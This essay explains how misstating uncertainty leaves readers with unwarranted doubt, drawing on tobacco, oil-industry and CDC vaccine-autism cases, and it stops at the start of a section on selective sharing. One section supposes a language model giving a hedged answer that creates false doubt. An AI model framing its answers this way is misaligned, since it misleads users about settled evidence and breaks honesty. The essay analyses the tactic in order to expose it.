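# Misrepresenting uncertainty to leave lingering doubt: how the tactic works and whether AI systems can use it

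## What it means to misrepresent uncertainty

Misrepresenting uncertainty means casting doubt on a well-supported claim without denying it. A writer makes the claim look less settled than it is, or a rival claim look more settled than it is, and leaves the reader with a doubt that an accurate account would have removed. Public-health researchers have documented the tactic mainly in industry campaigns, especially those about tobacco and climate change, but a writer can also use it in a single paragraph of a leaflet.

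An invented case shows how little it takes. Suppose that floor varnish contains a solvent, here called tarvene. Eleven studies have followed 40,000 varnishers between them. Ten found more asthma among workers who breathed the solvent than among similar workers who did not, and the eleventh, which was the smallest, found no difference. New cases became rarer in workshops that switched to another product. Some people suspect mould in old workshops instead; one study of 60 workers has looked into that, without a clear result. A safety leaflet could report all this accurately:

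> Tarvene causes asthma in varnishers. Ten of eleven studies found the effect, and new cases fell where workshops stopped using the solvent. Exposed workers develop asthma at 1.5 to 2.5 times the usual rate. Researchers do not yet know how tarvene harms the airways.

The leaflet could also exaggerate the uncertainty:

> Some research suggests that tarvene may play a part in asthma, but not all studies agree. Estimates of the risk vary, and scientists still cannot explain how the solvent would harm the airways. The question needs more research.

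Or it could leave tarvene almost alone and understate the uncertainty about mould:

> Asthma among varnishers has several possible causes, including tarvene. Mould triggers asthma, older workshops are full of it, and it explains most of the cases doctors see in the trade.

Neither distorted leaflet denies that tarvene causes asthma, and every sentence in the one that calls for more research is arguably true. But a reader of either would probably think the question is open, even though the evidence here settles it.

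### Credence, evidence and standards of proof

Philosophers use a number from 0 to 100%, called a credence, to express how likely a person thinks a claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident in a possibility, which is a credence of 0.8. New evidence should raise or lower the number. Suppose the accurate leaflet leaves a reader with a credence of 95% that tarvene causes asthma, and the leaflet with the exaggerated doubts leaves the same reader at 60%.

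The strength of a piece of evidence is a different quantity. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) explains it with an example from forensic science, where experts use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect is innocent. Experts commonly describe a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 as "strong support" for guilt. The probability of guilt also depends on how likely guilt was before the evidence came in. If the varnishers' record is 19 times as probable if tarvene causes asthma as it is if tarvene does not, a reader who began at 50% should end at odds of 19 to 1, which is the 95% above. A reader who began as a sceptic should end lower.

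Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, a DNA match may come with a likelihood ratio of ten million, and a defence lawyer may still reasonably ask about contamination or the size of the database. Such doubts about quality are legitimate, but a writer can still overstate or understate them.

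Most readers will never weigh eleven studies for themselves, so they rely on scientific consensus, which is broad agreement among the researchers who work on a question. Consensus gives an outsider a fair idea of how the evidence looks to the people who have read it, though it is not proof and can leave many details unresolved. A reader told only that "studies have not all agreed" doesn't learn how researchers see the evidence overall, since the sentence would be equally true of an evenly divided field.

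To decide what to do, a person needs both a credence and a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before they accept a claim or act on it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a workshop owner deciding whether to buy masks can act on much less, because masks are cheap and asthma is a serious illness. Two people can therefore both have a credence of 60% in a claim and disagree about whether to accept it or act on it, without either of them misrepresenting anything. A writer misrepresents the uncertainty when they hold the evidence on tarvene to the standard of a criminal trial without saying so, find that the studies fall short of it, and report the result as though the studies were weak.

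### Hedges and calibration

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "some evidence suggests". In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Marsili describes two effects of words like "perhaps". "Perhaps tarvene causes asthma" expresses a lower degree of belief than "tarvene causes asthma". It also commits the speaker to less, so the speaker is less accountable if the claim proves false. As an illustration, Marsili puts "certainly" at 1, "probably" at 0.75 and "perhaps" at 0.5, but warns that only their order matters, not the exact figures.

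Words like "likely" have no fixed numerical meaning in everyday English, so some institutions define them with numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100%. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has proposed using "likely pathogenic" for gene variants that are more than 90% certain to cause disease, though van der Bles and colleagues find no firm numerical basis for working out that certainty.

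Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence are true. Readers can check it when the confidence is given as a number. If a forecaster gives 90% to each of a hundred claims, about ninety of them should turn out true. Because calibration is a property of many statements, readers cannot judge it from a single leaflet. For one claim, they can check whether the wording fits the evidence. Honest hedging passes that test because it states as much uncertainty as the evidence leaves, about the part of the claim that the uncertainty affects.

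### Whether, how much and by what mechanism

The phrase "the part of the claim" is needed because a single claim can involve several uncertainties. Van der Bles and colleagues divide what people can be uncertain about into facts, numbers and scientific hypotheses. In the varnishers' case, it is nearly settled that tarvene causes asthma, but the size of the increase is known only as a range, from 1.5 to 2.5 times the usual rate, and the mechanism is unknown.

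These uncertainties are largely independent of one another. Every figure between 1.5 and 2.5 means that tarvene increases asthma. Cases fell where workshops gave up the solvent, which is evidence of an effect even without a known mechanism, though knowing the mechanism would strengthen it. Much of the distortion in the leaflet with the exaggerated doubts comes from placing real uncertainty about size and mechanism next to "may play a part", where readers will naturally take it as uncertainty about whether there is any effect at all.

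People also make the opposite mistake and treat certainty about an effect as a measure of its size. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the agency judges the evidence of a link to be equally good for both, which doesn't mean the two are equally dangerous. They report that this caused considerable public confusion, so a scale can mislead readers about what it measures even when experts apply it correctly.

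### The definition

With these terms in place, the tactic comes down to three conditions:

1. The evidence supports the claim strongly, even if it leaves some uncertainty.
2. The text presents a different degree of uncertainty from the one the evidence leaves, either about the claim or about a rival to it.
3. The reader keeps a doubt that an accurate account would have removed.

The definition applies only when there is strong evidence, so it excludes questions that are still open. If nobody had studied tarvene, it would be accurate to say "we do not know whether it causes asthma," even if the varnish makers found that convenient.

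Comparing a text with the evidence requires some idea of what an accurate text would contain. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a checklist for judging how well studies communicate their evidence to policymakers, suggests that authors state what they know, what they do not know, what further research could find out, and what people could do in the meantime to be on the safe side. It also checks whether they state how good the evidence is. By that measure, the accurate leaflet is decent but incomplete, because it doesn't say what people could do in the meantime.

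The condition about the reader separates lingering doubt from doubt in general. In the illustrative figures, a reader of the accurate leaflet is left with 5 points of doubt, all warranted, while a reader of the exaggerated one is left with 40, of which 35 are lingering doubt. Honest communication is meant to change credence to some extent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* says that the size of the uncertainty around a number should affect how accurate an audience takes the number to be. The tactic can also fail under this condition, since an epidemiologist who reads the exaggerated leaflet and is not persuaded has encountered misrepresented uncertainty but has no lingering doubt. In practice the 35 points are hard to observe because nobody can read both leaflets for the first time, so researchers have to compare groups of readers. The conditions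 don't cover the writer's motives, and whether the tactic requires intent is a separate question.

### Exaggeration and understatement

One definition covers both making things look less certain and making things look more certain, because raising a reader's confidence in one explanation can lower their confidence in another. Suppose a reader considers three explanations for the extra asthma among varnishers: that it comes mainly from tarvene, mainly from mould, or mainly from something else. Only one of these can be right, and a standard rule for credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Probabilism, requires the credences in such a set to sum to 100%. The accurate leaflet might leave the reader at 95% for tarvene, 2% for mould and 3% for something else. If the mould leaflet then raises mould to 40% and "something else" stays at 3%, tarvene can have no more than 57%.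 That is roughly the 60% where the exaggerated doubts left it, and the writer has hardly had to mention the solvent. Real readers do not keep their credences this tidy, and the effect occurs only between explanations that exclude each other. The word "mainly" is needed because mould and tarvene could each cause some asthma.

Marsili imagines a politician who believes, with a credence of 0.75, that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. "Certainly Iraq has weapons" overstates this belief by 0.25, and "perhaps Iraq has weapons" understates it by the same amount, but the overstatement seems more insincere to Marsili because people tend to hear understatement as prudence. This is a philosopher's judgement about examples, not a measurement, but it is plausible, and it suggests that exaggerated doubt attracts little suspicion because it sounds modest.

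Van der Bles and colleagues describe a real counterpart to Marsili's example. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings about how limited the intelligence was, but the public version left them out or made them too faint. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion in the dossier but called the handling of the warnings a serious weakness. The dossier clearly understated uncertainty, but it fits the full definition less well because it is doubtful that the evidence available in 2002 strongly supported the rival claim that Iraq had no such weapons.

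### Lying, paltering, false balance and marketing

Several neighbouring practices overlap with the tactic, and none of them is identical to it.

Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* sets out the usual philosophical account, on which a person lies only by explicitly saying something they believe to be false. A varnish maker who has read the ten studies and tells a customer that no study ever found more asthma has lied. If he says "perhaps tarvene plays some part", he has understated what he believes, but Marsili would not call it a lie, because "perhaps" commits a speaker to too little to count as an assertion. Lies can still serve the tactic, as with what the philosopher Roy Sorensen named knowledge-lies, which aim only to make someone less sure. In an example Marsili discusses, Pietro has a winning lottery ticket and knows the address to send it to. Luca, who wants to steal the ticket, says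 he believes the address is a different one. Even if Pietro doesn't believe him, the lie works if Pietro goes to check and leaves the ticket behind.

Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a negotiator who expects flat sales next year and says only that sales have grown consistently for ten years. The leaflet that calls for more research is an example of paltering about uncertainty, but the mould leaflet is not, because no evidence supports its statement that mould explains most cases. Paltering is broader than the tactic because it can create any false impression, not just doubt. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 65 executives on a negotiation course, and 80% regarded their own paltering as honest. The group is small and unusual, but the finding may help explain why a writer might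 hedge misleadingly with a clear conscience.

False balance gives two positions equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. A radio programme does this if it gives ten minutes to a researcher from the tarvene studies and ten to one from the mould study. The equal time is misleading even if both guests describe their own work with perfect accuracy. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) lists appeals to journalistic balance among 28 tactics drawn from five industries and organisations. It defines manufactured doubt as deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. In practice the term describes an organised effort, which might produce a single misleading leaflet as one part of its work.

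"Fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD, is a sales term. Gene Amdahl, who left IBM to found a rival computer company, used it in 1975 to describe what IBM's salespeople instilled in customers considering his machines. A salesperson might ask whether such a small firm will still be around in five years to do repairs. The aim is to worry customers into buying the familiar product, and there may be little evidence either way about the future they worry about. FUD is an example of the tactic only when good evidence exists, such as a long record of reliable repairs, and the salesperson hides it.

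### Text from a language model

All of these examples have a human author, but the definition also applies to text from a language model, an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and replies to a prompt (a user's question or instruction). In training, the model learns to predict which piece of text comes next. It then writes an answer one piece at a time, choosing each according to the predicted probabilities. Further training shapes the style of its answers, including how readily it uses words such as "may" or "certainly". How strongly a model favours an answer (its internal confidence) can therefore differ from how certain the wording sounds (its expressed confidence). Researchers already look for related behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes "doubt in environment" among its manipulative cues, meaning attempts to make a user unsure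 of information from the people and institutions around them, such as the news media. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) holds that a model's behaviour can count as manipulative without intent. A chatbot that answered a varnisher's question with the paragraph about mixed studies would meet the three conditions if the varnisher believed it.

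## Manufactured-doubt campaigns and the moves they used

The tobacco and oil industries left the fullest record of manufactured doubt, because lawsuits, leaks and reporting exposed many of their internal documents. Public statements seldom show what their writers believed, so these documents are useful for comparing what staff told one another with what their companies told the public.

### Tobacco

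By the end of 1953 the evidence against cigarettes was serious. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In December 1953 the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that mice developed tumours after having cigarette tar painted on their backs.

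The historian Allan Brandt describes the industry's response in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012). In the middle of that December, the heads of most of the large American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. Its founder, John Hill, thought flat denial would convince few people and that the companies should sponsor research themselves. His staff wanted the word "research" in the name of the companies' new joint body to lend weight to its announcements.

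On 4 January 1954 US tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

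In January 1954, the tobacco companies' claim that the link between smoking and lung cancer was unproven exaggerated real uncertainty. Doll and Hill had asked patients about their past habits, a design with known weaknesses, and some respected statisticians were unconvinced. But later that year, studies that followed smokers over time began to report results, and they also linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies kept asking for proof, so a position that was debatable in 1954 became less accurate each year.

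The new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, funded real science. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who thought heredity was central to cancer. According to Brandt, much of the money went to basic cancer biology and little to testing whether cigarettes caused disease. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a *JAMA* study of internal documents, found that industry lawyers helped to choose projects and that scientific merit played little part. The documents are a partial record. They came from an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), so they may over-represent whatever somebody thought worth leaking.

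One of the leaked papers is a July 1963 memo in which Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, assessed the damage the Surgeon General's coming report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that senior executives knew about the dangers of smoking by the early 1960s.

The industry's most quoted document is a nine-page proposal from 1969, whose author wrote that "Doubt is our product". The author argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" linking smoking with disease in the public's mind, and also a means of establishing a controversy. Some secondary accounts credit R. J. Reynolds with the proposal, but the archive record points to Brown & Williamson. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the record, which places the document in the Brown & Williamson collection under Bates numbers 690010951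 to 690010959, the serial numbers lawyers stamp on pages used in litigation. The next pages in the sequence are a memo ordering the project, written by John Burgard, Brown & Williamson's executive vice president for sales and public relations. The proposal is unsigned. SourceWatch suggests that a marketing supervisor named Robert Pittman wrote it, but calls this an educated guess.

The proposal was about advertising, and Brown & Williamson later developed advertisements for its KOOL brand with editorial text about smoking and disease, and tested them on focus groups. In another paper from the same file, which gives the project's objectives, staff call the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction", so the marketing department may have believed its own case. Even if it did, the proposal's author treated doubt as something to produce for commercial reasons, without addressing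 the state of the evidence.

Three years later Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the strategy to the institute's president. According to the extract that SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and by promoting research as "the only way to resolve the question of health hazard". This closely matches the definition of the tactic, and it comes from someone whose job was to carry it out. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled after a long civil trial that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public about the effects of smoking.

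Other manufacturers used similar methods. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by the epidemiologist David Michaels, takes its title from the 1969 proposal and describes disputes over workplace hazards such as benzene, beryllium and chromium. In these disputes, companies hired consulting firms to reanalyse unwelcome studies and argue that the results were too uncertain to justify stricter limits.

### Climate change

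Some people who worked for tobacco companies later disputed climate science. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the connection in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The book's best-known figure is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. From 1979 Seitz advised R. J. Reynolds on which medical research to fund. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later challenged the evidence for human-caused warming.

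The oil company Exxon's own climate researchers were fairly plain in private. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran one of the company's research laboratories, wrote to a colleague that "a clear scientific consensus has emerged" about the effects of carbon dioxide. The consensus was that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. Cohen's letter is an example of honest hedging, because he gave a wide range for the amount of warming without casting doubt on whether warming would happen.

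Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared statements of this kind with the company's public ones in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017). They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which were paid opinion-style advertisements in *The New York Times*. They coded each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, expressed doubt about this, or took no position. They made an allowance for doubt that was reasonable at the time, as some was in the early years. Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

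ExxonMobil rejected the study, accused the researchers of activism, and pointed out that its scientists had published their findings openly, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. In a formal 2020 comment in the same journal, the company also objected that it was misleading to compare the earlier advertorials with Exxon's research, because the advertorials were Mobil's and the two companies were separate until 1999.

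The point about the merger was a fair criticism of the original comparison. Supran and Oreskes answered it by analyzing a larger set of documents and treating each company separately, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The argument from open publication is weaker, because a company can be accurate in technical journals and still mislead newspaper readers, few of whom see those journals.

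Two planning documents show people deliberately trying to create doubt. One is a communications plan for climate science, drafted in April 1998 by a working group at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Its conditions for victory included ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in the science, and that recognition becoming part of the "conventional wisdom". The plan was a proposal, and it is less clear how much of it anyone carried out.

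The other document is a memo by Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, on how politicians should talk about the environment. He warned that voters' views would change if they came to believe the science was settled, and advised Republicans to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". The memo's exact year is uncertain. Most scholars give 2002, but others give 2001 or 2003, and Luntz himself pointed to 2001 when he told a group of senators in 2019 that he had been wrong. It was written no later than March 2003, when newspapers reported on it.

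Luntz's advice is useful evidence about the tactic because he openly described how it works. He asked politicians only to keep the public from learning how much researchers agreed, and not to prove that the climate was stable.

### A comparison of five industries

Goldberg and Vandenberg looked for shared methods in five well-documented cases of manufactured doubt: the tobacco industry, the coal industry and black lung disease, the sugar industry, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists. They began with tobacco documents and secondary literature, recording and defining each deceptive action they found. They then did the same for the other four cases, adding new tactics and widening the definitions where a case differed slightly.

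Of the 28 tactics on their final list, five appeared in all five cases:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the industry's position
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government agencies or laws

Blaming other causes and suppressing incriminating information each appeared in four cases. Goldberg and Vandenberg also sorted the tactics by audience. For instance, attacks on study design were aimed mainly at scientists, while blaming other causes could work on scientists, officials, courts and the public.

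Goldberg and Vandenberg's list is a good inventory, but it doesn't show that the five shared tactics are the most effective ones, as they claim. A tactic can be common because it is easy or obvious, and all five cases are campaigns that succeeded enough to become famous. To judge effectiveness, researchers would also need failed campaigns and some measure of what audiences believed. The counts also depend on how the coders separated the tactics. They recorded "inappropriately questioning causality" only for tobacco, and put the Marshall Institute scientists' attribution of warming to the sun under "blaming other causes". Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that no established criteria exist for identifying tactics and that they did not search the literature systematically.

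They are more careful about individual tactics, which prove little on their own because honest scientists also criticise study designs and hold conferences. They recommend weighing how many tactics appear and how serious each one is. They also distinguish people who create misleading material from those who pass it on, perhaps in good faith. A journalist who repeats a think tank's graph may not know that someone chose the data selectively.

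### Six moves

Many of the 28 tactics concern money, lobbying or personal attacks. Six moves depend on how a claim is worded, and the documents contain an example of each.

The simplest move is to demand certainty before action. Shortly before the 1997 Kyoto climate conference, Mobil argued in an advertorial that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Mobil was entitled to argue that emissions cuts would cost too much, but its wording made a disagreement about what to do look like a weakness in the science.

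Writers can also use doubt about a detail to cast doubt on the core finding. In a 2000 advertorial titled "Unsettled Science", ExxonMobil printed a graph of past surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, that showed large natural swings over three thousand years. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who had produced the data, objected that the company's use of them was misleading because they had no bearing on whether people were now warming the planet. Temperatures in one sea can vary for local reasons while the global average rises.

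A third move is to present a weak null result as evidence of safety. A null result is weak when a study found no effect but could easily have missed one. In 2003 James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a study of Californian non-smokers, partly funded by the tobacco industry. Women married to smokers had 0.99 times the lung cancer risk of women married to non-smokers, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.72 to 1.37. Earlier research had suggested that a husband's smoking raises the risk by 20 to 30%, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.3. That range lies inside the interval, so the study was compatible with both no effect and the effect found earlier. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that their results did "not support a causal relation", though they added that a small effect remained possible. This caveat mattered because a small effect was what the other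 studies had reported. The American Cancer Society, which had collected the original data, objected that in the 1950s and 1960s women married to non-smokers breathed plenty of smoke elsewhere, which would hide a difference between the groups.

In April 1954 the tobacco companies gave dissenters equal standing by sending more than 170,000 doctors a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. It collected statements from 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer. Doctors could not tell from it how many scientists had examined the evidence and accepted the link. In 1998 the Petroleum Institute's working group wanted a similar effect from the press. It proposed recruiting and training five scientists new to the climate debate, and counted it as a victory if "media coverage reflects balance on climate science".

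Calling for more research is normally harmless, and most scientific papers end that way. It becomes a way to prolong doubt when nobody states which result would answer the question. The "Frank Statement" promised research but did not say what finding would lead the companies to accept that cigarettes cause cancer. Panzer's memo, written eighteen years later, shows the purpose this served. The question could stay open indefinitely as long as only research could settle it and the industry recognised no finding as sufficient.

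Panzer also thought the old strategy was no longer enough. He complained that the industry gave people who wanted to defend smoking too few "ready-made credible alternatives", and he proposed overstating two rival explanations. One was that smokers become ill because their heredity and way of life differ from those of non-smokers. The other was that lung disease has many causes. Both are partly true, since smokers do differ from non-smokers on average, and asbestos and radon also cause lung cancer. But researchers had already examined such explanations and found that they could not account for how much higher smokers' risk was or why it fell after they quit.

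Goldberg and Vandenberg describe two other examples of the same move. The sugar industry drew attention to dietary fat as the cause of heart disease. The Marshall Institute gave White House officials a report that attributed global warming to the sun and omitted graphs that counted against the claim. Both alternative explanations were serious scientific hypotheses, which made them easier to exaggerate.

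### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

A recent dispute is harder to classify because the text came from a public health agency and its defenders present it as a correction. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had previously reported that studies show no link. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC describes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not excluded infant vaccines as a cause. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, was by then in charge of the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS).

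The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican physician who had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving assurances about the CDC's statements on vaccines.

HHS has a real argument for part of the new wording. The page quotes a 2012 report by the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion about that vaccine. Some infant vaccines have never been studied separately for a link to autism. The CDC argued that its former statement therefore went beyond the evidence and breached the Data Quality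 Act, which requires federal agencies to publish accurate information. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon called the revision a "common-sense update" in line with the department's commitment to transparency.

The critics mainly reply that researchers tested the proposed causes directly, even if they did not test every vaccine separately. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, a FactCheck.org article, describes this research. After a fraudulent study linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, researchers studied that vaccine. They later studied thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, then the aluminium salts that strengthen the immune response, and then the idea that children receive too many vaccines at once. They found no association with autism for any of these. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more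 than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people.

Critics also object to the page's standard of proof. Scientists can show that any effect is too small for large studies to detect, but not that it is exactly zero. The paediatrician Paul Offit told FactCheck.org that the page exploits this technicality. By the same standard, the CDC could never rule out a particular harm from any common exposure.

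The CDC weighs evidence inconsistently on its page about vaccines and autism. It acknowledges that earlier reviews found, with "a high strength of evidence", no association between MMR and autism, but it then discounts the studies because they are observational and "cannot prove causation". Researchers cannot ethically run a trial that withholds the vaccine from children, so the better evidence the CDC asks for will not arrive. Yet on the same page the agency cites a correlation over time between aluminium in vaccines and autism diagnoses as a reason for further study. That evidence is also observational, and it is much weaker because it compares national trends and doesn't show what each child received.

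The page is also least accurate about aluminium. A Danish study of more than 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The CDC mentions this result, then singles out a 67% increase in one diagnosis, Asperger's syndrome, among children born in certain years. That figure comes from the study's supplementary material, which contains over 540 secondary comparisons. If there were no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result, about 27 would do so by chance (0.05 × 540), and roughly half of those would point towards harm. Readers who don't know about the other comparisons can't tell that a single alarming figure is unremarkable.

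Larson (2025), a scientist who sent HHS a formal request for correction, found the same practice elsewhere on the page. The CDC writes that about one in two surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a role. Larson traces this to a survey in which 42 of 77 parents blamed immunisation. Not all her objections are sound, and she wrongly claims, for example, that "mitochondrial disorders" is not a medical term. But her point about the survey is correct, and even a much larger survey of parents' beliefs would be poor evidence about what causes autism.

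The page also cites a study of the hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC says the study met the criteria for reliability and found a threefold risk of autism, but adds that federal reviewers judged the evidence insufficient. The journal retracted the paper in May 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Study linking autism and vaccines retracted* reported that an independent review had found fundamental flaws, including that the analysis rested on only 31 children with autism. Neither author agreed with the retraction. The CDC was still citing the study two months later, according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

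The CDC uses several of the six moves here. It asks for certainty, extends a gap in the evidence about particular vaccines to vaccines in general, and promises further research without explaining what result would satisfy it. The agency could defensibly have written that large studies find no link between autism and MMR, thimerosal or aluminium, and that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately. Instead, it presented the whole claim as lacking evidence, which made the uncertainty look much larger than it is.

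HHS has since made one small change. In July 2026, while Cassidy was withholding his support from Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee for CDC director, the department replaced the footnote about the Senate agreement with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and backed her (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website*). The new footnote is true, but under that heading it invites a false inference, because researchers can rule out one suspected cause without knowing the real ones.

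Three days later, when a CNN interviewer asked whether the page was a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation, Cassidy said it was not (Mother Jones, *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again*, 2026). On 30 July he said the administration had committed to further changes (Owermohle, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*, 2026). In early September the CDC page still opened with its November 2025 wording. In a national survey that August, 18% of adults sided with that wording and 27% were unsure (International Business Times, *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds*, 2026). A single poll cannot show how many of them the page had influenced.

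## How misstated uncertainty changes belief, and why the doubt lasts

Models and experiments come closer than polls to isolating the effect of a misleading text. A model predicts how much a distortion would change the conclusions of someone who reasons correctly from her beliefs about the evidence, while an experiment measures how much it changes what real readers believe.

### A reader who reasons correctly

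Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a degree of belief, is easiest to apply with odds. The reader multiplies her odds on a claim by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a safety inspector has never heard of tarvene, the invented solvent, and starts with a 50% credence that it causes asthma, or odds of 1 to 1. She then reads one large study that found harm. A sound study would have a 99% chance of finding harm if tarvene causes asthma and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The finding is 99 times as likely if tarvene causes asthma, so her odds become 99 to 1 and her credence rises to 99%.

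Next she reads an article that accepts the study's result but raises questions about its methods. It persuades her that there is only a 60% chance the study is sound. An unsound study would tell her nothing, because it would find harm half the time whether or not tarvene causes asthma. To work out how likely the result now is, she averages over the two possibilities:

- If tarvene causes asthma: 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.794
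- If it does not: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3.9, so evidence that should have counted 99 to 1 now counts less than 4 to 1, and her credence is 79%. Her reasoning is sound, and her only error was believing what the article said about the 60%.

The article also describes a varnisher who has used tarvene for forty years and breathes perfectly well. His case is only weak evidence that tarvene is safe. Suppose 8% of varnishers develop asthma if tarvene is harmless, and 16% do if it causes asthma. A varnisher picked at random then has a 92% chance of being healthy in the first case and an 84% chance in the second, so his good health counts only 1.1 to 1 against the claim that tarvene causes asthma. If the inspector weighs it correctly, she ends up 78% confident in that claim. If the article leads her to treat it as 4 to 1 against, she ends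 up 49% confident.

The two distortions do far more together than either does alone:

| The inspector's view of the study | Healthy varnisher counts 1.1 to 1 | Healthy varnisher counts 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly sound | 99% | 96% |
| 60% likely to be sound | 78% | 49% |

Overrating the anecdote lowers her belief by about 3 points while she trusts the study, but by 29 once she doubts it. A weak rival explanation or a striking counterexample therefore has little effect on a well-informed reader until something else has weakened the main evidence.

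Even 79% may be low enough to prevent action. Suppose the inspector can ban a substance only if she is at least 90% sure that it is harmful. She would ban tarvene at 99% but not at 79%, although she still thinks it is probably dangerous. A much less persuasive article would also have prevented the ban. If it had convinced her only that there was a one-in-five chance the study was unsound, her credence would have been 89%, still below the threshold. But if she needed only 60% to recommend masks, doubt about the study alone would not change her decision. Partial doubt is most useful to people who want to stop an expensive decision, because institutions usually demand strong evidence before making one.

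More research can repair the damage if the inspector thinks the studies are independent. If two further studies find harm, and each has an independent 60% chance of being sound, her credence rises from 79% to 98%. But the article may have persuaded her that all studies of this kind share one flaw, which would make them agree whatever the truth is. Then three studies leave her credence at about 80%, and further studies can't raise it because they don't reduce the 40% chance that all of them are worthless. The CDC's objection to observational studies of vaccines works this way, because a reader who accepts it has no reason to change her mind when another such study appears.

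### Selective sharing

The article misled the inspector about how strong the evidence was. A writer can also mislead people by choosing which genuine results to pass on. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of this practice, which they call selective sharing, to find out whether the tobacco industry's methods could have worked.

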